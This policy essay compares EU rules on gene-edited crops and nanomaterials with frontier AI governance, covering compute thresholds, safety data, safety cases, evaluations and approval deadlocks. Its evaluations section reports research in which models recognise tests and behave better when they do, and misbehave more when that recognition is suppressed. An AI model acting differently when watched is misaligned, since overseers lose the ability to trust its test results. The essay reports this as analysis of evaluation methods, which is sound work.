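Two pending lawsuits could still overturn the EU's new GMO rules. The campaign site GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia is suing the Parliament and the Council before the Court of Justice (case C-1034/26). The organic plant breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat and others are suing before the lower General Court (case T-622/26).

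Slovakia was one of six states that voted against the law when the Council of the EU (2026) adopted its position. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, told reporters that he worried about the health effects of modified food and that the whole thing was only about business, according to *Fico* (2026) on the Czech news site Týden.cz. The consumer group SAFE (2026) says the legal argument is that the judges ruled in 2018 that all NGTs are GMOs, so the same rules must apply to them. In a *Joint appeal to reject the deregulation of genetically modified organisms* (2026), supporters had urged the government to argue on further grounds, including the treaty articles on precaution and on consumers' right to information, and the Cartagena Protocol.

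The argument from the 2018 ruling looks weak by itself. The judges were interpreting a directive, which lawmakers can change, and the new regulation still defines NGT plants as genetically modified but exempts category 1 from the GM rules. Slovakia therefore needs an argument based on the EU treaties, most likely the precautionary principle, and would usually have to show that lawmakers made a manifest error.

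A German coalition of breeders, farmers and food companies, whose suit appears to be T-622/26, directly challenges the scientific basis. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* reports the coalition's argument that category 1 plants are not equivalent to conventional ones. The coalition also argues that without a register of fields or any buffer zones, GM-free growers will have to pay to keep their crops separate, which would violate their property rights and their freedom to run a business. But the court may never rule on these arguments because of a standing requirement that the coalition's lawyer, the European law specialist Gerd Winter, had previously criticised. His *Not fit for purpose* explains that private applicants must be individually concerned, which EU judges take to mean that the act singles them out, and a law that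 affects every organic farmer does not do that. Member states do not have to meet this test, so the Slovak case is more likely to be decided on its substance.

In the regulation's preamble, the defendants, the European Parliament and Council, argue that plants which could have arisen without gene editing carry risks comparable to those of conventionally bred plants and deserve the same treatment. They cite a 2021 Commission study, which found the GM procedure disproportionate for many such plants given the available safety evidence. Slovakia's own Academy of Sciences also supports the law. ENSSER (2026), a network of scientists critical of the reform, replied that the academy gave no evidence for the benefits it listed and ignored substantial risks.

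The science seems to support equivalence well for a plant with one or two small edits, but less clearly for a plant near the upper limit. Conventional breeding could in theory produce any 40 of the permitted changes, but would hardly ever produce the particular 40 a breeder wanted. Labelling is a separate question, because a shopper may want to know about the method even if the risk is the same. In June 2026 the High Court in London ruled that the British government had acted irrationally and unlawfully in dropping mandatory labelling and traceability for gene-edited organisms, according to GMWatch's *Review 606*. That ruling does not bind EU judges.

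### Particle size

The European Commission's 2022 definition of a nanomaterial covers solid particles if at least half of them, by number, have one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometres. Very thin fibres and plates also count. Counting particles instead of weighing them can give odd results.

A powder with equal numbers of spheres 50 and 1,000 nanometres across, all of the same material, counts as a nanomaterial because half its particles are in the nano range. Volume grows with the cube of the diameter, so one large sphere weighs as much as (1,000 / 50)³ = 8,000 small ones. The small spheres therefore make up only 1/8,001 of the powder's mass, or about 0.01 percent.

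A second powder, in which 49 percent of the spheres measure 90 nanometres and 51 percent measure 110, does not count as a nanomaterial because just under half of its particles are smaller than 100 nanometres. Those particles still make up about 34 percent of its mass. Someone who inhaled a milligram of each powder would take in more than 2,000 times as much nano-sized material from the second as from the first.

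Counting particles makes sense because a tiny share of the mass can contain an enormous number of them, and in some of the early rat experiments small particles did much more damage than the same mass of larger ones. A limit based on mass would exclude most of the small particles. The Commission also added a partial correction that excludes materials with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. By the 6/*d* formula, that is the surface of spheres 1,000 nanometres across. The first powder has 6.01, so it is only just covered, and it would not be covered if its large spheres measured 1,100 nanometres.

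Even a perfect particle count would not show how dangerous a material is. Long carbon nanotubes seem more dangerous than short ones, but both meet the definition. RIVM notes that particles below 30 nanometres are also hard to measure, and that a high background level of natural particles can hide the added ones. It also doubts that rules written for nanomaterials will identify the hazards of other advanced materials, such as the ultrathin sheets called MXenes.

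The trigger also varies from one EU law to another:

- The cosmetics regulation of 2009 covers only materials that are insoluble or persist in the body and that somebody made on purpose. It has no 50 percent rule.
- The novel foods regulation of 2015 also requires intentional production, but it includes larger clumps that keep properties characteristic of the nanoscale.
- REACH uses the 50 percent rule from the Commission's 2011 definition to decide what is a nanoform, the version of a substance that needs its own data.

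Our first powder would count as a nanoform under REACH, but if it dissolved in water, it would not count as a nanomaterial in a face cream. Some differences between laws are reasonable, since a soluble particle does not stay a particle for long. But the Commission's definition is only a recommendation, so updating it doesn't change any law until lawmakers amend that law too.

### Training compute

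A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. No other easily measured feature gives regulators such early notice, and three laws use it:

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions |
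| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | General-purpose models, which the law then presumes to pose systemic risk |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | The fullest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

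New York changed its conditions before they applied. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models whose training compute cost over $100 million, and models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced the $100 million test with California's revenue test but kept the compute figure at 10<sup>26</sup>.

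The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how a strong model can stay below the EU threshold. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 with comparatively little extra training, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests in January 2025.

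Better algorithms are one reason a fixed compute threshold can come to miss models as capable as those it covers now. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

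Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and it picks up some of the large model's skill without repeating its training. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples. One resulting model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while OpenAI's much more general GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent. Training the small model had used less than a tenth of the compute set as the EU threshold. The model was good at a narrow range of tasks, but that can be enough for misuse.

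Computation at run time does not count toward a training-compute threshold. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, the model solved 74 percent of the same competition's problems with one attempt each. With no further training, it reached 93 percent when OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts per problem and used a scoring system to choose among them. A user with enough money can therefore get more out of a model than its training compute would suggest.

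The false alarms come from large models that are not especially dangerous. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. Because companies keep building larger models, a fixed compute threshold covers more of them each year, including many that are well behind the best.

Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on the danger it is meant to catch, and a single number cannot track both kinds. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If the danger lies in being the first to have an ability that nobody has studied or prepared for, it should rise with the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes both effects. Cheaper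 training gives more people access to an existing ability, but it also benefits the largest developers, who will usually discover new dangers first, which gives society some time to prepare.

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than they seem to. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute only as a first filter for picking which models to examine more closely. Compute seems reasonable for that purpose, but it should not be used as a measure of risk.

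### Capability, developer size and use

The main alternatives fail in different places:

| Trigger | When regulators know it | What it misses | What it covers needlessly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient, distilled or specialised models | Large models that are weak or out of date |
| Capability | During or after training | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Models whose abilities look dangerous only in a test |
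| Developer size | From the accounts | Small or new firms with strong models | Minor models from large firms |
| Use | When someone deploys the model | Theft, misuse, or loss of control inside the developer | Harmless tools in a listed sector |

Capability is the trigger closest to the danger, and the only one of the four that would treat a distilled model like its parent if both can do the same things. But someone can test for it only once the model exists, when thieves could already copy it. Developers also have a reason not to look hard for an ability that would bring them new duties. Lawmakers could keep such a trigger current by writing the feared ability into law and letting a technical body replace outdated tests.

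Developer size is easy to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), favour this kind of trigger because much of the risk depends on how a company behaves across all its models. They suggest measuring size by annual spending on AI research and development, with a billion dollars as an example threshold. Spending seems a better measure than revenue because a company can raise billions of dollars before it has a product to sell, as Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, did. Legislators could link the threshold to the cost of the largest training runs so that it would not need constant revision.

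A trigger based on use most resembles Canada's rule for crops. The AI Act already has one for systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and the Commission can add more uses. This kind of trigger suits harms that depend on context, but it does little about a general-purpose model that someone steals or misuses, because criminals do not register what they use it for.

How quickly regulators can correct a trigger may matter more than which one they choose first. The EU will have taken ten years to adjust its rule for gene-edited plants, from the ruling in July 2018 until the new law applies in July 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, it would fall about 33,000-fold in that time. The new law allows faster changes to the genetic criteria. The Commission can amend them if it publishes a scientific justification and neither the Parliament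 nor the Council objects within two months, or four if either asks for more time. It cannot change the two excluded traits this way.

The AI Act contains a similar power to change the compute threshold, and it also allows exceptions for individual models. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. California's process is slower. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

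## Who must prove what: safety data, missing tests and developer evaluations

Once a GM crop triggers regulation, EU law requires its developer to produce evidence about its safety, and the developer loses if that evidence is missing. The same applies in principle to nanomaterials. How much protection this gives depends on whether a test exists that could detect the harm.

In the earlier break-even example, a 10 percent chance of harm was just enough to justify blocking a product. Suppose the developer runs a test and finds nothing wrong. If the test detects nine in ten harmful products and never flags a safe one, a clean result lowers the chance of harm to about 1 percent. If it detects only one in ten, the chance falls to about 9 percent, and the regulator has learned little.

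### Comparing a GM crop with its parent

Food contains thousands of substances, some of them harmful in large doses, so nobody can prove outright that a soybean is safe. Under the guidelines of the Codex Alimentarius, the United Nations food standards body, assessors compare the GM crop with a closely related conventional plant that people have long eaten safely. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) explains that the differences between the two plants then determine what else needs testing.

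Bayer's soybean MON 94313, which tolerates four herbicides, went through this process. The company applied in September 2022 to import it for food and feed, and the expert panel of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published its opinion in January 2026. Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of genetically modified soybean MON 94313 (application GMFF‐2022‐6595)*, go through these steps:

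1. Molecular description. Sequencing found a single insert of 10,196 DNA letters, which interrupted no known soybean gene. The plant makes four new proteins, two of which the panel had already assessed in other crops.
2. Composition. Only two differences from the parent needed a closer look. Unsprayed plants had slightly less of the amino acid methionine (0.62 percent of dry weight against 0.65) and slightly more of a known soybean allergen (0.83 percent against 0.77). The panel considered both harmless. The methionine figure was exactly the average for the other conventional varieties in the trial.
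3. Toxicity. Mice that received one of the new proteins through a stomach tube developed lesions in the upper airways. Bayer blamed the tube, repeated the study with the protein mixed into the feed, and found no adverse effects. The panel weighed both studies with the other evidence and saw no safety concern.
4. Allergenicity. The new proteins did not resemble known allergens, and a stomach enzyme broke them down within half a minute, apart from small fragments that lasted longer.
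5. Environment. Because Bayer asked only to import the soybean, the panel mainly considered spilled seeds and the possible transfer of genes to bacteria. An application to grow the crop in Europe would also have to cover insects, wild relatives and changes in weed control.

The composition step needs many conventional varieties because some differences will appear by chance. An assessor who compares 80 substances, and accepts a one-in-ten risk of a false difference for each, should expect about eight differences between identical plants. Knowing a crop's normal range, such as that for soybeans, helps the assessor identify these false differences. The EU makes applicants measure that range again in every set of field trials, while regulators in other countries get it from a public database. Garcia-Alonso, Alcalde and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape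 of genetically modified crops*, calculate that the EU requirement takes at least 12,800 measurements for a herbicide-tolerant maize, compared with 2,560 in a typical study elsewhere. Most of them work for seed companies, but the arithmetic follows from the EU's rules.

The comparison is good at finding changes in measured substances, but it could miss a new toxin that nobody looked for. That risk is the best argument for testing the whole crop in animal feeding studies.

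### The compulsory rat study

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* requires a 90-day rodent feeding study for every newly engineered plant line. EFSA had recommended the study only where earlier steps left a specific doubt. The European Commission replied that it could not define how much doubt was enough, that some national food agencies wanted the study every time, and that the study would improve consumer confidence. It made the study compulsory "for the time being".

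A whole-food study can reveal an unknown toxin only if the toxin is potent or plentiful, because animals can eat only so much of the food. For example, a new protein might make up 0.01 percent of soybean meal. A rat that eats 80 grams of feed per kilogram of body weight a day, 30 percent of it soybean meal, would then take in 2.4 milligrams of the protein per kilogram. In Bayer's 28-day studies of purified proteins, mice received up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day, over 400 times as much. Feeding the rats much more soybean meal would unbalance their diet and make them ill for reasons unrelated to the protein.

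The EU funded two large projects to find out what such studies add. Between 2012 and 2018, GRACE fed rats the insect-resistant maize MON810 for 90 days and for a year, and G-TwYST fed them the herbicide-tolerant maize NK603 for up to two years. G-TwYST was partly a response to a 2012 paper by Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues, which reported tumours in rats fed NK603 and which the journal later retracted. Neither project found any health risk. Their joint brief, *Animal Feeding Studies for GMO Risk Assessment* (2018), concluded that feeding studies without a specific hypothesis add very little, and recommended ending the requirement for them.

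The campaign site GMWatch objected that companies' own analyses always find the GM crop equivalent to its parent, so requiring feeding studies only after a warning sign would have meant no studies. The objection is fair, because companies control the warning signs. The projects also tested two crops that were probably safe, so their clean results could not show how often feeding studies would catch a harmful one. But the dose problem suggests they rarely would, and GMWatch's objection is a better argument for independent composition tests than for more feeding studies in rats.

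The European Commission had bound itself to publish a review of the requirement by 30 June 2016. The industry group EuropaBio later complained in The Parliament Magazine that it had still not seen one. The requirement has remained, and EFSA's panel enforces it even where it sees no scientific need:

- In *Assessment of genetically modified soybean DAS‐44406 × FG72 (dossier GMFF‐2025‐34192)*, the panel called animal studies on the soybean unnecessary. It still found that an older rat study on one of the parent lines, which had raised no safety concerns, did not meet the regulation.
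- In 2020 the panel left another soybean's assessment unfinished, partly because the company had fed its rats beans from unsprayed plants. Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues (2024), in *Statement complementing the EFSA Scientific Opinion on application (EFSA‐GMO‐NL‐2015‐126)*, report that a new study on 96 rats found no adverse effects either.

The regulation lets applicants omit a study that is not scientifically necessary. However, Garcia-Alonso and colleagues say that EFSA rarely accepts such requests.

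### "No data, no market" for nanomaterials

REACH makes companies register a chemical substance before they make or import a tonne or more of it a year. Germany's Federal Environment Ministry says the law is based on the precautionary principle, and the law's slogan is "no data, no market". Since January 2020 companies have also had to describe each nanoform's size, shape and surface, and provide safety data that apply to it. The European Chemicals Agency's *Webinar on revised REACH annexes for nanomaterials* (2019) introduced companies to a shortcut that lets them treat similar nanoforms as a set.

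ECHA expected registrations for about 300 substances, an estimate based on the Belgian and French national inventories and an EU list of cosmetic ingredients. Far fewer arrived:

| Date | Substances | Registrations covering nanoforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 36 | 95 |
| March 2021 | 81 | 247 that had passed a completeness check |
| September 2021 | 130 | 441 |

The first row comes from an ECHA press release reported by JD Supra. The same report says half of the incoming dossiers failed the completeness check. The second row comes directly from ECHA, and the third from a talk by one of its officials, Holmqvist (2021), in *Does European regulation improve trust in nanomaterials?*. She said some companies still did not know about their duties, and others produced no data because they were unsure which test methods applied. The estimate of 300 may also have been too high, because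 the French inventory covers quantities as small as 100 grams, far below the REACH threshold.

German authorities report in the Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) that many of the dossiers that did arrive lack required data, including data identifying the nanoform. They also say that too few internationally standardised test methods are adapted to nanomaterials. The full review, *Information requirements for substances in nanoform* (2025) by Germany's occupational safety institute, BAuA, calls the 2020 rules a good first step and proposes changes to the law.

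Eurocolour and VdMi (2025), two trade associations of pigment makers, dispute this and say there are no data gaps. They argue that many pigments became nanomaterials only when the EU defined the word, so studies from decades ago already tested the nanoform. This is convincing for a pigment that a company has always made the same way, provided the company can show what particle sizes the old study tested.

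The complaint about test methods is harder to answer. To predict whether a chemical will build up in body fat, toxicologists normally shake it with water and an oily alcohol and measure the ratio of the amounts that end up in each. Nanoparticles do not dissolve and reach an equilibrium between the two liquids, so the ratio is meaningless for them. *25 years of research and regulation* (Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and reports that the OECD was still developing nano-specific methods for environmental fate, movement through the body and dustiness. The review *Towards a more effective and efficient governance and regulation of nanomaterials* (Van Teunenbroek, Baker and Dijkzeul, 2017) estimated that adapting tests and laws to a new generation of materials takes at least ten years. In March 2026, *New publications on fulfilling information requirements under REACH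 for MWCNTs*, by the consultancy FoBiG, still described the required data as difficult to generate for carbon nanotubes, which toxicologists had studied for over twenty years.

Read literally, "no data, no market" should keep a product off the market if a required test is missing. According to CosmeticOBS, ECHA reminded companies that unregistered nanomaterials within the law's scope were on the market illegally. But ECHA also estimated that far more nanomaterials were already on sale than companies had registered. Regulators were apparently unwilling to ban established products just because nobody had agreed how to test them, so in practice the lack of evidence favoured producers.

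### Voluntary reporting and the price of testing

Britain and the United States first tried voluntary reporting for nanomaterials. The British environment department ran its scheme from September 2006 to September 2008 and received 13 submissions, 11 of them from companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its scheme in January 2008. By the end of 2009, 31 companies had reported on 132 materials, but only four had agreed to join the more demanding programme for producing new data. In its interim report of January 2009, the EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market.

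Companies had little reason to volunteer safety data on nanomaterials, since a firm that reported a worrying result would draw attention that its silent competitors avoided. The EPA did not issue a compulsory reporting rule until 2017, and that rule required companies to hand over what they already knew but not to run new tests. Britain relied on REACH and never set up a compulsory register. France has had one since 2013, and Germany's environment agency, UBA, lists others in Denmark, Belgium and Sweden.

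Cost was another obstacle. In *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation* (2009), Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar estimated that testing the nanomaterials already in use in the United States would cost $249 million if most were safe and needed only simple screening, and $1.18 billion if all needed long-term animal studies. At plausible levels of company spending, thorough testing would take 34 to 53 years. They recommended cheap tests for all the materials and expensive tests only for those that looked hazardous.

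*A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check that advice. It divides the cost of a test by the number of years in which its results support a correct decision, counting later years for slightly less. Over a 20-year period, a $5 million test that takes ten years and leads to the right decision 90 percent of the time costs $0.85 million per correct year. A $1 million test that takes one year and leads to the right decision 70 percent of the time costs about $0.1 million per correct year, making it over eight times better value. The measure ignores how bad the wrong decisions are, so it suits a large backlog of mostly mild hazards much better than a product that could cause a catastrophe.

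### What frontier AI developers must show

Western frontier AI laws require developers to assess their models and disclose some of the results. These were the main duties in late 2026:

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California | New York, from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Safety framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office | Published safety framework and a public report on each model | Largely as in California |
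| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluations, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour | Summary of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk | Largely as in California |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

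The EU duties in the table apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet them. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did, but must then show by other means that it complies. Signatories must examine four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must normally bring in outside evaluators. In the model report, they must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

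The EU, California and New York laws all require developers to produce evidence, but none makes them wait for a regulator to accept it before releasing a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test a model itself and order its withdrawal, but it has to justify doing so. In California, a developer faces penalties mainly for breaking its own framework or making false statements. New York's original bill came closer to putting the burden of proof on developers. It would have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that clause.

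These laws mostly avoid naming specific tests. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended this approach while safety practices are immature, because detailed rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The compulsory rat study is good evidence for their view. But they also wanted regulators to oversee closely how companies apply the principles, and to build up their own expertise urgently. Nanomaterial companies that were unsure which tests applied often ran none, which shows why those conditions matter.

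### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case, the developer must explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, which makes gaps easier to find than in a list of required tests.

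*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that a developer could make for the safety of an AI system. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy enough to behave well even though it could do harm. For very advanced systems, developers might eventually defer to the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

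To argue that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, a developer lists the steps a novice would need help with, tests the model on each, and shows that it fails at one or more essential steps. The developer must also show that the testers drew out the model's best performance and that nobody could easily make the model more capable after release. If either claim is wrong, the conclusion no longer follows.

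Stronger models make this argument harder to defend. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous. Anthropic let missing evidence count against its own product, as a precautionary law would, although no law required it to.

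A safety case can also be an empty exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that its safety case had missed the fire hazard because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe. An AI company with a launch date has a similar reason to assume from the start that its system is safe, so a safety case is worth little unless a competent outsider tries to refute it.

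### Model evaluations and nanotoxicology in 2005

In 2005 the term "nanotoxicology" was still new, and the field had no agreed definition of its subject, few reference materials and no test guidelines of its own. The OECD set up its working party on nanomaterials a year later.

Some of the early results were also wrong because the material interfered with the test. In *Oops They Did It Again! Carbon Nanotubes Hoax Scientists in Viability Assays* (2006), Wörle-Knirsch, Pulskamp and Krug exposed lung cells to nanotubes and measured survival with a common dye test. The nanotubes bound to the dye, so the test wrongly suggested that about half the cells had died. A test with a different dye showed healthy cells.

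AI evaluators have a similar problem, but theirs tends to hide harm instead of exaggerating it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In early 2026 the evaluation group Apollo Research saw so many signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was detecting tests that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

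Anthropic has tried a fix comparable to changing the dye. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The method is promising, but nobody yet knows whether it fully removes the effect of test recognition on the model's behaviour.

Evaluators also struggle to infer real danger from test scores, as toxicologists struggle to infer harm to people from tests on cells. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 answered 44 percent of difficult laboratory questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent in their own specialities. A randomised trial of 153 novices did not show the large benefit that this score would suggest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026),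 Hong and colleagues report that 5.2 percent of those with access to AI models completed a set of core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. They estimated that AI changed the success rate on a typical task by a factor of between 0.7 and 2.6, so the trial does not exclude a large effect. Companies had also released stronger models by the time the paper appeared.

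Some tests are too easy. In February 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had almost run out of tasks hard enough to make the model fail. Anthropic's own automated tests of the model's ability to do AI research were also too easy. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher, and none of them thought it soon could.

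Evaluations are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. AI evaluators have an advantage over toxicologists because they can repeat most tests in hours and do not need animals. But toxicologists' findings stay useful for longer, because a carbon nanotube made to the 2005 recipe is still the same material. An AI evaluator who took ten years to perfect a test would be applying it to models very different from those that existed when the work began.

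## Who decides, and why decisions stall

Evidence leads to a decision only if someone has the authority and a reason to make one. In the EU, scientists assess the evidence on GM crops, but national governments vote on the product, usually without reaching a decision.

### One maize, six steps

Farmers in the EU have been free to plant Monsanto's insect-resistant maize MON810 since 1998. An authorisation lasts ten years, so the company asked for a renewal in 2007. An application for planting goes through these steps:

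1. Application. The company sends its dossier to the authorities of one member state, who pass it on to EFSA, the EU's food safety authority.
2. Scientific opinion. EFSA has six months, but the clock stops whenever it asks the company for more data. It gave a favourable opinion on MON810 in 2009.
3. Draft decision. The European Commission has three months to propose approval or refusal. It starts from EFSA's opinion but may also weigh "other legitimate factors".
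4. Committee vote. Officials from the member states vote on the draft. A qualified majority takes 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.
5. Appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the Commission can revise the draft or take it to a committee of more senior officials, who vote under the same rule.
6. Final decision. A qualified majority in favour obliges the Commission to approve the crop, and a qualified majority against obliges it to refuse. If neither side has one, the Commission may approve the crop but does not have to.

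The renewal of MON810, a GM maize, reached the appeal committee in 2017. *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* (Hundleby and Harwood, 2018) reports that 14 governments voted against renewal, eight voted for it and six abstained. Neither side reached the minimum of 16 votes out of 28. The Commission then authorised the maize for food and feed but did not decide on planting. An old authorisation stays valid while a renewal is pending, so farmers in Spain and Portugal can still grow MON810, the only GM crop grown in the EU.

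Another insect-resistant maize, Pioneer's 1507, met the same deadlock with the opposite result. Pioneer applied in 2001, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. The Commission then delayed for so long that in 2013 the EU's General Court ruled it had unlawfully failed to act. When ministers discussed the crop in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, but under the voting weights of the time they fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject it. The Commission still did not approve it, and twenty years after Pioneer's application European farmers could not plant it. The law's default rules for when nobody decides are the only reason MON810 stayed legal while 1507 stayed illegal.

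### Why governments cannot agree

EFSA assesses whether a GM crop is safe, but governments vote on whether they want it. They may oppose it because of seed patents, the risk to organic growers, or their voters' dislike of GM food. More evidence of safety does not address these objections, so another EFSA opinion seldom changes a vote.

The voting rule also makes it easy for governments to avoid a choice. An abstention counts towards neither majority, so a government whose farm and environment ministries disagree can abstain and let the Commission take the blame. In a 2015 review, the Commission acknowledged that the final decision on GM products, once returned to it only in exceptional cases, now normally was. Two years later it proposed to ignore abstentions in the appeal committee. In the MON810 vote, that would have left 14 of 22 governments (64 percent) against, enough to reject the crop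 if they also represented enough of the population. The governments did not adopt the change.

The people harmed by a delay have no vote on the decision. A government rarely hears from the farmers who would have grown a useful crop it blocked, but it can expect a scandal if it approves a harmful one. BASF waited 13 years for approval of its starch potato Amflora, according to Policy Options, a Canadian magazine. The European Commission approved the potato in 2010, but the EU's General Court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had not submitted its revised draft to the member states. By then BASF had withdrawn Amflora, citing a lack of market acceptance.

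The six steps alone do not explain the deadlock. The EU approves new medicines through a similar sequence of scientific opinion, Commission draft and committee of member states, and those decisions rarely stall. In every country, patients and their doctors complain if a new medicine is late.

### How long approval takes

GM crop approvals took longer on average in the United States than in the EU. Smart, Blum and Wesseler, in *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops in the United States*, found an average of 1,763 days in the EU between 1996 and 2015, and 2,467 days in the United States between 1998 and 2015, a difference of about 1.9 years, or 40 percent. Their earlier working paper, *Genetically Engineered Crops’ Authorizations in the US and the EU*, found a similar pattern, with EU times falling while American times fell until 1998 and then rose.

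However, the American figure includes the field trials, while the European one starts with the application, by which time the company has finished most of its trials. Most EU approvals were also only for imports. When a vote on imports ends without a result, the Commission normally approves the product. It has been much more reluctant to do so for planting, and since 1998 it has authorised only one new crop for European fields, Amflora. The United States had approved over 100 GM crops by 2015, according to Kenneally and O'Farrell (2025).

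Pesticides made from living microbes allow a fairer comparison, because the EU and US times are both measured from the application. Frederiks and Wesseler (2018), in *A comparison of the EU and US regulatory frameworks*, found that registration took about 1.6 years longer in the EU, even without counting part of the national stage that follows. They attribute the difference to the number of authorities involved and inflexible rules. US law also sets the Environmental Protection Agency deadlines of 4 to 18 months, depending on the type of application. Some of the EU's slowness therefore has nothing to do with the politics of GM food, and legislators can reduce it, as they did with a 2009 reform of the pesticide rules that cut the average time at EU level by 476 days.

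### The moratorium, the national bans and the opt-out

Between October 1998 and May 2004, the EU authorised no new GM crops, although no law required a halt. In June 1999, the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The five countries held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority.

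The Commission could still have approved crops itself when ministers failed to decide. It had approved an insect-resistant maize this way in January 1997, over the objections of most governments, and seemed unwilling to do so again. It largely stopped putting applications to a vote. The moratorium ended after the new labelling rules took effect, when the Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn on which ministers had again failed to agree. The moratorium worked as a bargaining tactic, but it also led to a defeat for the EU at the World Trade Organization.

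A safeguard clause also let individual governments provisionally restrict a crop that the EU had already approved if new evidence pointed to a risk. Austria, France, Germany, Hungary and five other states used this clause, emergency measures or socio-economic arguments to ban the planting of MON810. Hundleby and Harwood point out that EFSA found no scientific basis for any of the safeguard bans. But when the Commission asked ministers in 2009 to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans, 22 of 27 governments refused, agreeing that each country should be free to reject a crop even though they could not agree on whether to approve one.

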